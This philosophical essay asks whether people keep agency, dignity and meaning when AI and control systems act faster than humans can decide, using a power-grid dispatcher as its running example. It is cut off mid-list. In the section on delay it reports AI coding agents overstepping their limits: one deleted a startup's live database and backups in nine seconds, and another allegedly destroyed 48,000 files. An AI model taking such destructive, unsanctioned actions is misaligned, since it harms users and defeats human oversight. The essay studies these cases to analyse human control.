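# Human Dignity and Meaning When AI Systems Act Faster Than People Can Decide

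## What the question asks and the ideas it depends on

Automated systems now carry out many tasks faster than a person can notice what is happening, understand it and respond. People who build or regulate such systems mostly treat this as a safety problem and ask whether a human supervisor can stop a mistake before it does damage. But many people also think that taking part in decisions is part of a worthwhile life, and that letting someone take part is a way of respecting them. This raises the philosophical questions of whether people can still take part in a way that matters when systems act too fast for anyone to decide in time, and whether their dignity and the meaning of their lives depend on taking part.

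### The grid dispatcher

Suppose a dispatcher runs a city's electricity grid. On a winter evening, a transmission line fails and supply drops below demand. Within a second, her control system shifts power between the remaining lines and, when that is not enough, disconnects two districts to keep the rest of the city lit. An alert appears on her screen, but by the time she has read and understood it, the two districts have been dark for about half a minute.

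In October she wrote the priorities that the system applied: hospitals and water pumps keep their supply longest, and no district goes dark twice in a week if another can take its turn. She can halt the system at any time. This prevents further disconnections but does not restore power to the districts already dark, which takes about an hour. She also answers to the households she cuts off. They telephone her office that night, and later she has to explain at a public meeting why their street lost power.

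The *execution layer* is the part of a system that carries out actions, as opposed to the part that sets its aims and limits. Here it is the software and switches that move power and open circuits. The dispatcher's list of priorities is a *standing instruction*, which is a rule, aim or limit that a person sets in advance and a system applies later without further approval. The *time gap* is the difference between how long a person needs to decide and how long the system needs to act, which for the dispatcher is about twenty-nine seconds. The *intervention window* runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment when anyone can change the result, and for the two dark districts it closed before she had finished the first line of the alert.

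### Wiener's argument

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, gave the first clear statement of the problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against a reassuring view of his day. On this view, because people build machines, nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put in, and so people can step in and change its course at any time.

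Wiener granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine they build, but he saw no guarantee that they would do so in less time than the machine takes to do its work. Machines were already far faster than people over a limited range of operations, so an operator might not understand what a machine had been doing until long after it had finished. People could still criticise the machine in theory, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". To avert a disaster, their understanding has to keep pace with the machine's performance. Wiener gives the example of a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react to seeing it.

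The argument about lateness does not depend on the machine being clever. Wiener stressed that machines can outdo people at a task without exceeding human intelligence. He also expected the brain to stay ahead of the machine at some level of reasoning, at least for a long time. That forecast looks much shakier now than it did in 1960, but the argument was never based on it.

It rests on Wiener's claim that "human action is a feedback action". A person reaching for a cup moves her hand, sees where it is, and corrects the next part of the movement. Control can therefore fail even when a person has all the power she needs, because she may lack the information she needs to know when to use it. Wiener compares two patients who cannot stand up. One is paralysed and cannot move his legs. The other has locomotor ataxia, and his muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but he cannot sense his body's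 position. The dispatcher is like the second patient. Her halt button works, but she doesn't know she should press it during the one second when doing so would help the two districts.

Speed in this argument is relative. Another of Wiener's examples is a bottle factory set to produce as much as possible, whose owner may go bankrupt on unsaleable stock before he learns he should have stopped production six months earlier. The damage happens faster than the owner learns of it, even if the machines move slowly enough to watch. Wiener thought the same trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He applied this to the individual scientist, who sees only a small stretch of a process in which fifty years are like a day.

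He advised people to take care beforehand. If a machine will act so fast and irrevocably that nobody will have the data to intervene, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. For the dispatcher, this means getting the October list right. The advice is sound, but it does not replace feedback. Suppose that on the night of the failure, one of the two districts had a school hall full of people sheltering from the cold. With enough time, someone could have told her, but the list contains only what she knew or could guess when she wrote it.

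### Speed, capability and intelligibility

Complaints about fast AI systems tend to mix up three properties: being faster than a person, being more capable (better at getting the right result), and being hard to understand. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), for instance, lists among the obstacles to supervision that the details of an agent's work are dense, long and quick to appear. Treating these difficulties as one does little harm when someone is trying to supervise an agent, since they tend to occur together. It does more harm when the question is about dignity and meaning, because the difficulties have different solutions.

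They also occur separately. A household fuse breaks a circuit faster than anyone could reach the switch, but it is a simple piece of wire with no intelligence, and it is easy to understand. Systems can also match people while being slower. *Rational Use of Time for Social Coordination in Humans and AI* (2026) reports an experiment with a cooperative card game in which players try to get through as many cards as possible in as little time as possible. Computer-use agents, AI systems that operate a computer much as a person would, could match the human success rate but took much longer to finish. Some text-based language models beat even the most efficient human games on both success and time, though the times are only loosely comparable because those models played in simulated time steps rather than real time.

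Intelligibility and speed are also separate problems. *Relic* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of software teams whose members are AI agents, distinguishes a "representation mismatch", where people find the agents' work hard to understand, from a "temporal mismatch", where the work moves too fast for them. In four walkthroughs by the system's own designers, a clearer display did not remove the gap in speed. This is weak evidence, but the result is what one would expect. An obscure alert widens the time gap because it takes longer to read, but a better-worded one might only cut the time the dispatcher needed from thirty seconds to twenty, when she had one second.

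We can find out which worries come from speed alone by supposing that the system could hold the grid steady for ten minutes and ask the dispatcher before disconnecting anyone. Her halt order would then arrive in time, she could hear about the school hall, and the households could get a warning and perhaps even a chance to object. The worries that this delay would remove all arise because people can decide or object only after the system has acted. Other worries would remain. If the system is better than she is at choosing which districts to disconnect, she still has reason to follow its advice and may still wonder what purpose she serves. If she cannot follow its reasoning, more time may not help. Waiting also doesn't settle whether the system has the right aims.

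The order of events matters more when people cannot undo an action. According to *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), familiar tools such as emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work well on AI agents, and irreversible actions make this problem worse. Speed also differs from autonomy, which is how much a system may do without asking. *Deliberate Pacing for Human Oversight in Agentic Software Development* (2026) treats when people get involved as a separate dimension, and warns that a person who steps in too early may not yet know enough to decide well.

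### Agency, meaning in life and dignity

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* broadly defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. On the standard conception, to act is to do something intentionally, usually for a reason, or to bring something about by doing so. If someone turns on a light and this alerts a burglar, alerting him counts as her action even if she didn't know he was there. Some philosophers reject this conception and locate agency in the power to initiate an action, possibly for no reason at all. Others, following Harry Frankfurt, think that persons differ from other agents in reflecting on their own motives. None of these definitions, as stated, limits how much time may pass between an act and its effect. Agency also differs from the *sense of agency*, the feeling that one is the author of a movement or its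 effect, which does not always match whether one actually is.

*Meaning in life* is what makes a person's life worthwhile or significant. The meaning *of* life, or whether humanity as a whole has a point, is a separate topic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Meaning of Life* (2007, revised June 2026), most analytic philosophers agree that meaning in life is good for its own sake, that it comes in degrees, and that it is distinct from both happiness and moral rightness. For example, a life spent in Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that supplies its user with pleasant experiences, could be very happy, but very few people would call it meaningful. A scientific discovery can add meaning to a life without making the discoverer morally better. There is less agreement about what meaning consists of. Some proposals, such as having a noteworthy impact,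 seem to require results in the world, while others, such as devotion to a higher good, may not.

*Inherent dignity* is a worth that every person has equally, without earning it, and cannot lose. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 uses "dignity" in this sense. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dignity*, the word had no stable use in this sense until about 1830 to 1850, and before then it mainly meant elevated rank. If dignity is inherent, no control system, however fast, can take it away from the dispatcher or the households, but people can still fail to respect it in the way they build and use such systems.

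A person has *dignity as standing* when other people and institutions treat her as someone whose word and case count, so she can have more or less of it and can lose it. One root of the idea is a passing remark by the philosopher Joel Feinberg that what we call human dignity may simply be "the recognizable capacity to assert claims". Stephen Darwall similarly ties dignity to the authority people have to make claims on one another. Jeremy Waldron explains how one word can cover both a person's inherent worth and how she is treated. When a man who is free in law is held in chains, calling him free is also a demand for his release. In the same way, to speak of a person's dignity is to assert her rank and to demand that others recognise it. A woman who phones about the blackout and reaches only a recording may have lost some standing, though her inherent dignity is unchanged.

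### Scanlon's three values of choice

It is not obvious what people lose when a system makes good decisions without them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gives the most useful account of what they might lose in *The Significance of Choice* (1988). He starts from the fact that it is often good for a person to have what happens depend on how she responds to the alternatives under the right conditions. He later reworked the account in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

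One of Scanlon's examples is an anniversary present. If a husband wants only a present that his wife will like, he would do best to let her pick it. The *instrumental* value of a choice is its value as a means to a good result, and here her choice has more of it than his. He wants to choose the present anyway, because his choice will show how well he remembers what she likes and how much trouble he was willing to take. Scanlon calls this *demonstrative* value, and in *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013) he renames it "representational". If the husband's mother insisted on choosing the present for him, she would imply that he is not competent to do it, since people generally expect a grown man to manage this himself. He could resent that even if she has better taste. He would be missing the *symbolic* value of choice, which Scanlon illustrates with teenagers whose mothers insist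 on picking their clothes. According to *The concise argument*, an editorial in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Tom Walker has used symbolic value to help explain why choice matters to patients.

Scanlon does not claim that the list is complete, and he stresses that each value depends on circumstances. A diner who cannot read the menu may eat better if a friend orders. Having a choice can even be worse than not having it. Someone who has to give a job either to a friend or to a stranger may prefer that someone else decide, so that the outcome need not reflect her view of their merits or her loyalty to her friend.

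On this account, having a choice matters more than going through the motions of making one. Scanlon's 2013 essay opens with a person rushing to meet a deadline who clicks "Agree" on terms he has no time to read. Whether the click binds him depends less on what was in his mind than on whether he had the choice under suitable conditions, and having enough time is surely one of those conditions. By this standard, the halt button gives the dispatcher no choice about the two districts that are already dark, though it does give her a choice about a third district. She had a choice about the first two only in October, when she was choosing a rule and could not know whom it would affect.

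The dispatcher and the households also have different stakes on this account. Scanlon observes that in moral argument we take it as given that people should be able to choose what they wear and whom they live with, but we think it much less important that they choose what other people wear or eat. The dispatcher is deciding about other people's light and heat, and her reasons for wanting the choice come from her job and from what she owes the households. The households want some say over their own homes, which is the stronger interest by Scanlon's weighting.

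Slowness clearly threatens the instrumental value of choice. The dispatcher cannot improve a result that is final before she responds, so she can help the two districts only through the list. The effect on demonstrative value is much less clear. The list might show her judgement and her care for the city just as well as a decision on the night would, or it might be too general to show very much. Symbolic value depends on what people expect of one another, and nobody thinks less of a dispatcher for being slower than a circuit breaker. But if grids, hospitals and banks all run without waiting for anybody, people may stop expecting human decisions to count, and it is hard to say whether that would humiliate everyone or no one. The main dispute is whether slowness also deprives people of the demonstrative and symbolic values of choice.

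## How a human decision comes too late to have an effect

Slowness can keep a person out of a decision in three ways. The event may be over before she can respond. She may have time to review any one case but have far more cases than she can review. Or she may be able to answer every request the system sends her, but so slowly that her employer sets it to stop sending them. The dispatcher could face all three problems in one winter, and they have different remedies.

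### Delay

A person can change a result only if she notices the problem, understands it, decides what to do and does it before the intervention window closes. If $W$ is the length of the window, the condition is:

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}} < W$$

Suppose the dispatcher takes four seconds to notice the alert, twenty-two to read and understand it, three to decide and one to press the halt button. She needs thirty seconds in total but has only one. Moving the button closer would save less than a second. Even if a better display let her understand the alert instantly, she would still need eight seconds.

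Somebody often chooses how long people have to stop an AI system. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, an AI coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. Afterwards, some rental firms could not find the records of people arriving to collect their cars. Hardly anyone could have worked out what the agent was doing and stopped it in nine seconds.

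In *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*, Jacobs (2026) reports that the startup's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the systems around the agent more than the agent itself. The cloud provider let a single command delete the data without confirmation, and the backups were on the same storage volume as the live data. A confirmation step would have held the deletion until Crane answered. A recent backup stored separately would have let him reverse it even days later. His only usable backup was three months old, so he permanently lost only the data added since then.

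### How fast people are

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so 10 bits are enough to pick one of about a thousand possibilities.

They take a task, count only the differences in behaviour that matter to it, and work out how many possibilities a person chooses among each second. In typing, how hard someone strikes a key doesn't count, because it makes no difference to the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Typists rely on this predictability and slow down sharply if they have to type random characters.

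To address the objection that this measures only how fast fingers move, Zheng and Meister use contests that separate looking from moving. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all possible ones takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. In The Transmitter's *Explaining ‘the largest unexplained number in brain science’*, Meister concludes that neither the fingers nor the voice is a tight bottleneck.

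The figure is an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister say that many of their estimates are accurate to within a factor of two, and their table ranges from about 5 bits per second for pressing the key that matches a lamp to 30–50 for recognising objects. Reading is 28–45 and speech is 39, although they think the speech figure is too high because language is repetitive.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist who was not involved in the work, told The New York Times (2024) that it leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight". The dispatcher's task is conscious, so his criticism does not apply to it. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that all the estimates come from people acting through their bodies on fixed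 tasks, so people could be forming plans internally at a faster rate that nobody has yet measured.

If there were such a stream, a direct link between brain and computer might tap it. Elon Musk has described this as the purpose of his company Neuralink, because he considers fingers too slow. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk's brain would still communicate at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead. Their evidence suggests that the hands and voice already keep up with thought, so bypassing them would gain very little. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, though he added that nobody really knows why it exists.

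Jiang expects brain implants to bring real gains at first, especially for people whose bodies are damaged, and then diminishing returns. This is partly because a brain prepares words and movements that the person may then drop, so a signal from an implant counts as what she wants to say only once she has selected and confirmed it. An implant might save part of the last second by detecting that the dispatcher was about to press the halt button, but she would still have to read the alert herself.

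If the dispatcher's city has forty districts, there are 780 ways to choose two of them, which is a choice of nearly ten bits. At 10 bits per second, she would use up the whole window just picking a pair, even if she already knew everything relevant. An alert of 600 characters would take her 13 to 21 seconds to read at the speeds Zheng and Meister cite. This arithmetic is rough, because we can't infer from an average rate over a long task how soon a first response can come. People can press the right key for a lamp within a few hundred milliseconds, so the dispatcher could react to a lamp in time, but she could not weigh one district against another.

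### How fast AI systems are

Language models produce text in tokens, pieces of words that average about four characters in English. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that its GPT-5.6 Sol model could run at up to 750 tokens per second, as much as 14 times the standard speed. OpenAI has since extended the mode to newer models, according to its documentation page *Fast mode*. Two months before OpenAI's announcement, Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.5-Pro-UltraSpeed* (2026) reported more than 1,000 tokens per second from a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). At 750 tokens per second, a model writes in one minute what a person needs around 70 to 110 minutes to read.

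But a model can produce text quickly and still take a long time to finish a job. On Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late 2026, the highest-scoring model took an average of 41.5 minutes per task and more than three minutes to begin its answer. Some much weaker models took under two minutes per task. The best models use their speed to work through long chains of reasoning and many intermediate steps.

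An agent can work for forty minutes and still leave a person only seconds to intervene. If its first thirty-nine minutes look normal, they do not add to the time the person has to act, unless the agent showed its plan at the start and someone had a chance to read it.

Fast models can also help people keep up. OpenAI says its engineers use Ultrafast mode during outages to read logs and suggest causes, while remaining responsible for judgement and deployment. OpenAI is describing its own product, but the use makes sense because an outage may last an hour, and cutting the time needed to understand it from twenty minutes to two could let a person act before it ends. The dispatcher's one-second window is too short for this kind of help.

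### Volume

A reviewer can run out of time even when no single case is urgent. Suppose the utility also asks the dispatcher to check the system's routine switching, and a careful check takes three minutes, so she can do 20 an hour. If the system takes 2,000 actions an hour, she can check only 1% of them carefully. If she tries to look at them all, she has 1.8 seconds for each, enough to read about one line of text, and she approves decisions she has not considered. To check everything properly, the utility would need a hundred dispatchers working without a break.

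How much work it takes for a person to check an AI system's actions in advance depends on whether they review each action or the command that starts them. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an allegation that Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code destroyed a developer's work at a rate of about 466 files per second. At three minutes per file, checking those deletions in advance would have taken 2,400 hours, more than a year of full-time work. But if a single command started them all, it would have been enough to ask the developer once before running it.

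When the cases really are separate, the dispatcher can check a random sample. This works fairly well for faults that repeat. If 100 of the 2,000 actions share a fault, her twenty checks have nearly a two-in-three chance of catching at least one, and she can then correct the rule behind it. If only one action is wrong, she has a one-in-a-hundred chance of seeing it. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to protect the system as a whole, but it does little for a household that loses power through a one-off mistake.

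The dispatcher would do better if the system passed her the cases that most need a person. Du and colleagues suggest that a team of AI agents could handle routine, reversible matters, summarise recurring ones periodically, and refer high-impact, irreversible or unresolved ones to a human. They also warn that heavy filtering can hide important disagreements. Whoever writes the filter decides in advance which cases the dispatcher will not see.

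### The cost of waiting

Suppose the system does stop and ask. If it works for two minutes between questions and waits ten minutes for each answer, it works a sixth of the time.

On the night of the blackout, restoring power takes about an hour. If the system stops every two minutes to ask whether the next step is safe, and the dispatcher needs ten minutes to reply because households keep telephoning, the thirty questions would keep the two districts dark for six hours instead of one. The people in the cold flats would want the system to stop asking, so the pressure need not come from a manager trying to save money.

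Faster systems make this pressure worse. If the system did its two minutes of work 14 times as fast, it would finish in under nine seconds and then wait ten minutes as before. A utility that paid for that speed would get only about 18% more done in a day. If it dropped the questions, it would get the full 14-fold increase, and the hour of work would take a little over four minutes.

How much of the ten minutes does she actually need? *Leverage Laws* (2026), a framework for measuring what people gain by working with AI agents, gives a formula for the time it takes to exchange $I$ bits of information:

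$$t_{\text{exchange}} = \frac{\alpha I}{\rho_{\text{in}}} + \frac{(1-\alpha) I}{\rho_{\text{out}}}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of the information that goes from the person to the agent, $\rho_{\text{in}}$ is how fast she can speak or type it, and $\rho_{\text{out}}$ is how fast she can read or hear the rest. Suppose she reads a 1,200-bit question from the system at 40 bits per second and speaks a 100-bit reply at 20 bits per second, which the framework treats as roughly the upper limit for speech. The exchange takes 35 seconds. The formula does not count the time she spends thinking, but she is probably busy with something else for most of the ten minutes. If she could answer in 35 seconds, the system would be working about three-quarters of the time. The utility could achieve that by giving the telephones to someone else, but she would then spend her evening waiting for questions.

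### What happened when people joined a team of agents

Du and colleagues ran into both delay and the drawbacks of waiting when they tried to fit a person into Relic, their system of AI agents that develop software together. In their first interface, P1, the person was another member of the team. She had to work out what was blocked, which evidence was current and who was responsible for a decision. If she asked why something was blocked, the agents might keep working while she thought about the answer. P2 added a "secretary", an AI agent that helped her delegate work. In P3, the secretary became her main point of contact. It summarised the team's work, told her which decisions needed her and showed her the evidence if she asked.

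Four people tried both P2 and P3, using each to look into ongoing work, ask for a change and respond to decisions that needed human judgement. P3 was consistently easier to follow and greatly reduced the mismatch of representation, but not the mismatch of time. The other agents carried on while people were reading a summary or considering whether to approve something, and an agent with enough authority over a pending item could settle it before the person replied.

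All four testers were on the author team, but none had helped design or build Relic or its interfaces. The results are descriptions rather than measured times, so they cannot be used to estimate how often people miss their chance in this way. They do show that someone can understand an issue well and still miss the chance to act on it.

The testers could also pause the whole team while they thought. This gave them control, but Du and colleagues point out that a team that paused for every important decision would keep stopping to wait for its human operator. They list some compromises, such as waiting only before irreversible actions, slowing down some of the work, or letting another member proceed after a deadline, in which case whoever sets the deadline decides how long the person has.

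### The slow-motion comparison

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch uses a slow-motion film of a railway station, in which people barely seem to move, to explain what a large difference in speed could mean. He asks his listeners to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than people do. In one calendar year, such systems would have 10 million years of experience, and people would seem to them about as active as plants or rocks.

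The figure of 10 million seems to come from dividing a chip's clock speed, about a billion cycles per second, by the roughly one hundred times per second that a brain cell can fire. This is a poor measure of thinking speed, because a chip needs an enormous number of cycles for a single step of reasoning. A factor of a hundred is easier to defend, and is close to how much faster current models write than people read. Even for a system only a hundred times faster than the dispatcher, her ten-minute wait would be like nearly seventeen hours.

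The usual reply is that thinking faster does not make the rest of the world faster. Cells in a laboratory grow at their own pace, factories have to move and shape materials, and courts have to hear people speak. Kinetic energy also rises with the square of speed, so a drone flying a hundred times faster would need at least 10,000 times the energy. In the dispatcher's city, the control system can reroute power within a second, but the repair crew still has to drive to the failed line.

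This reply is right about how long many results take, but people could still lose their place in the process. Firms that can route work around slow people have an advantage over firms that can't, and some surroundings are slow only because people built them for people. Zheng and Meister give the example of roads, which engineers designed for drivers who process 10 bits per second. They suggest that once the last human driver retires, we could rebuild the roads for much faster machines, and people would then be wise to keep off them.

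Slow physical processes can also give people time to intervene. If a system takes a second to choose an experiment that then runs for a week, someone may have most of the week to stop it. The speed of the choice matters much less than how soon its effects become irreversible, provided somebody is watching and has the power to stop the experiment.

### Which windows are really short

Physics sometimes leaves people little time to decide. When a power line fails, the extra load can damage the remaining lines or shut them down, and waiting for the dispatcher might black out the whole city. A driver about to hit a pedestrian has equally little time. Competition and conflict can also shorten the time available. A company under attack from fast software cannot make the attacker wait, and a trader who pauses to think may lose the deal to someone who doesn't. A rule that makes every trader pause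 at once can give them time that no trader could secure alone.

Many other windows only seem short. Software can reject a loan or benefit application in a second, but the applicant may not need the money until the rent is due next week. A person could review the decision before then if the office has enough staff and the applicant knows whom to ask. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, but the task didn't require it to be final so soon. The dispatcher has 1.8 seconds for each routine action because she has so many to handle, and many of them could have waited until the afternoon.

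The blackout includes both kinds of decision. The dispatcher had no time to choose the first two districts to disconnect. If the grid is steady after that, the system can give her several minutes' notice before it disconnects a third. She has much of the next hour to influence the order in which homes regain power, and days to decide which district should lose power next if another line fails.

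## Whether deciding in advance counts as acting

In October, when the dispatcher wrote the list, she made her only decision about the two districts that later lost power first. Writing the list was clearly an action, but it is less clear whether she also cut off those districts on the winter evening, or whether their blackout was merely a result of what she had done months earlier. Philosophers disagree about what makes an event something a person does, and the leading accounts imply different conclusions about her.

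### Guidance

Many philosophers think that a movement is an action if the person's beliefs and desires caused it and make sense of it. Harry Frankfurt rejected this view in "The Problem of Action" (1978). He imagined a man at a party who intends to spill his drink as a signal for a robbery to begin. The thought makes him so anxious that his hand trembles and the drink spills. His beliefs and desires caused the spill, but only by accident. Frankfurt argued that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person guides it while it is happening.

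To guide something is to be ready to correct it, even if no correction is needed. In Frankfurt's best-known example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with his speed and direction and never touches the controls. He still guides the car, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so more or less effectively. Di Nucci, in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, concludes more generally that guiding something requires being able to intervene, but not actually intervening.

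The dispatcher was prepared to intervene but could not do so for the first two districts. She was more like someone who points a car down the hill, releases the brake and gets out. But if the system gives her several minutes' notice before disconnecting the third district, and she reads the notice and lets the disconnection go ahead, she guides it without touching anything. The system's log could look the same in both cases, showing a disconnection and no human command.

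Frankfurt's account gives little support to the idea that the system's own corrections could count as the dispatcher's guidance because they serve aims she set. He distinguished a person's own guidance from the workings of mechanisms that we cannot identify with her. For example, a person's pupils widen in the dark and keep adjusting as the light changes, but she does not guide those adjustments. If a mechanism inside the dispatcher's body can operate without her guidance, there is little reason to count the operation of switches across the city as her guidance.

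However, Frankfurt was explaining what it takes to perform a movement, and people also do things through events they cannot steer. Someone who throws a stone through a window has broken the window, even though they could not guide the stone after letting go. Similarly, we could say the dispatcher cut off the two districts by writing the list. The comparison is imperfect because the thrower can see the window, while the dispatcher chose a rule that the system then applied to districts she had not picked out.

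A related dispute is whether a person can perform an action she could not have avoided. Galen Strawson (1986), in *On the inevitability of freedom (from the compatibilist point of view)*, argued that a person cannot act unless she is able to do otherwise at the moment she starts. Capes's *Unavoidable Actions* defends the possibility of unavoidable actions. The dispute does not affect the dispatcher's case, because she could have written a different list in October and so meets even Strawson's stricter condition for the action she performed then.

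### Plans

Michael Bratman thinks philosophers of action have paid too much attention to what people are doing now and too little to what they intend to do later. People are "planning creatures", he wrote in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), and they often decide in advance what to do. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, he gives two reasons. Deliberation takes time, so deciding early lets people act on careful thought when there is no time to think. They also need to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later activities.

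Both reasons apply to the dispatcher. She had weeks to decide in October but has only one second during the failure. The managers of hospitals and pumping stations can also plan around her list, which they could not do if she made a new choice each time.

Plans are only useful if people mostly stick to them. Suppose someone is on her way to the theatre and learns that the tickets cost more than she expected. If she reconsidered, she might choose a concert instead. But reconsidering takes time and may upset her other arrangements, so it can still be reasonable for her to carry on. On the night of the failure, stopping to reconsider could leave the whole city without power, and hardly any improvement in the choice of districts would justify that risk.

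For Bratman, following an earlier decision is an ordinary way to act, so the list need not be a poor substitute for deciding on the night. *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time* (Bratman, 2017) describes a case with similar time pressure, in which someone expects to be rushed at an interview that evening and decides beforehand how to answer certain questions.

But the interviewee is present for the questions and fills in the details of her partial plan as she speaks. Her earlier intention shapes her answers because she still has it during the interview. As Bratman points out, it does not "reach its ghostly hand over time" and shape them by itself. The October list works without any such intention on the night, since the system would apply it even if the dispatcher were asleep.

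People who carry out their own plans also notice when something is wrong. Bratman says we seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider a plan and mostly rely on habits of spotting problems. A hall full of people sheltering from the cold would make almost anyone think again before cutting the power. The control system will respond to the shelter only if somebody thought to give it information about shelters and a rule for using it.

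Bratman argues that planning ahead is not enough for a person to govern herself over time. She must also govern herself at the relevant moments along the way. Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he cannot follow the Sirens' song. He manages his later conduct very well, but he does not govern himself while the song lasts.

The dispatcher is only partly like Ulysses. Ulysses wants to break free and the ropes stop him, but the dispatcher has no conflicting wish during the second in which the system acts, because she does not yet know that anything has happened. She is closer to his position if she reads about the school hall half a minute later and wants its power back at once. Even then, Ulysses had good reason to distrust his later judgement, whereas the dispatcher would have been glad in October to have her later judgement consulted.

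How she treats the list between October and the failure also matters. According to *Diachronic Agency* (2022), people cannot act directly at a distance in time, so they have to sustain a long project through what they do from moment to moment. If the dispatcher tests the list, asks hospitals about their needs and corrects mistakes, the list is part of her continuing work of running the grid. If she writes it and forgets it, she has less claim to be running the grid through it in January.

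### Principles

Christine Korsgaard (2008) gives advance decisions a still more central place. *Self-constitution in the ethics of Plato and Kant* compares a person to a city with a constitution. In her "constitutional model", appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to accept it, and spirit, the part of the soul that Plato compares to a city's soldiers, carries out the decision. An action belongs to a person when it comes from this whole arrangement rather than from some force at work in her. Korsgaard rejects the "combat model", in which reason and passion fight and the winner moves the body.

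This model already separates deciding from carrying out, as the execution layer does, and it gives principles a special role. In *Self-constitution*, Korsgaard argues against "particularistic willing", deciding to do something on one occasion without treating the decision as relevant to any other. She argues that someone who willed this way would be no different from whichever impulse happened to move her, so to be an agent, a person has to act on principles that apply beyond the case in front of her.

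By this standard, the dispatcher acted as an agent in October. She compared the claims of hospitals, pumps and households and chose an order she was willing to apply to everyone. Suppose the system had instead given her five seconds on the night, and she had panicked and pressed the first button she saw. She would have intervened in real time, but on Korsgaard's view she would have been less of an agent than when she wrote the list.

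Garnett (2011), in *Practical reason and the unity of agency*, doubts that Korsgaard's argument against particularistic willing succeeds. The dispatcher's case does not depend on that argument. The list counts as something she did as long as acting on a principle is one way of acting, and Korsgaard's critics can accept that.

Korsgaard's account of exceptions raises a more serious difficulty. She thinks that we hold most of our principles provisionally. We apply them to every case of a certain kind unless there is a good reason not to, and we revise them when we find one. The school hall is a good reason to revise the list, but nobody can discover that reason during that second. The dispatcher can revise the list for next time if someone tells her about the hall.

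### Responsibility for an earlier choice

A drunk driver who causes a crash may be too drunk to control the car. We still hold him responsible because he chose to drink when he knew he would be driving. Philosophers call this *tracing*. A person can be responsible for something she could not control when it happened if it resulted from an earlier choice she was responsible for.

Tracing requires an account of what made the earlier choice a responsible one. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza give an influential account, which they call "guidance control", though it differs from Frankfurt's idea of guidance. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) explains its two conditions. First, the process that leads to the action must be *moderately reason-responsive*, so that in a wide enough range of circumstances the person would recognise strong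 reasons to act differently and act on them. Second, the process must be the person's own. She has to believe, on the basis of her evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that other people may praise or blame her for this. Someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has made the coin part of her way of deciding, so she cannot blame it for the result.

The dispatcher met both conditions in October. If a doctor had told her that a clinic needed constant power, she would have moved it up the list. She also knew she would have to face the households the system cut off. We can therefore trace responsibility for the disconnections to her. Tracing can bring credit as well as blame, so she deserves some thanks if the hospitals kept their power because of her list.

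Courts have treated mechanical traps similarly. In *Katko v. Briney* (1971), the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld damages against a couple who had rigged a shotgun to fire when anyone opened a bedroom door in their empty farmhouse. They were not there when it shot a trespasser in the leg, but this was no defence, because the law did not let them use a device to do what they had no right to do in person.

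How far responsibility can be traced back depends on what the person could have known at the earlier time. If someone secretly drugs a driver's tea, responsibility for the crash traces to that person. Manuel Vargas noted that nearly everyone in the debate relies on tracing, but he has also argued that people often cannot foresee what their earlier choices will lead to. The dispatcher could foresee that some households would be cold, but she is responsible for the people in the school hall only if she should have asked where people might shelter.

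Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a case close to hers. In split-second emergencies, pilots of modern aircraft defer by default to collision avoidance systems. Van den Hoven argues that a pilot therefore has a duty before take-off to check, or have others check, that the system will let him do what he ought to do. But he has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics. If one of them fails to do their part, responsibility for an accident may trace to that person instead. The designers must also make it reasonably easy for users to check the system.

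So the dispatcher should also have tested in October what the system would do with her list when several lines failed. If the manufacturer gave her no way to run such a test, it shares the responsibility. Without this qualification, an employer could use tracing to blame a supervisor who never had a real chance to find the fault.

### The tracking and tracing conditions

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on these ideas to say when people have *meaningful human control* over an autonomous system. The term comes from debates about weapons that select and attack targets on their own. They propose two necessary conditions:

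- *Tracking:* the system must demonstrably and verifiably respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices or layers of software separate people from its effects.
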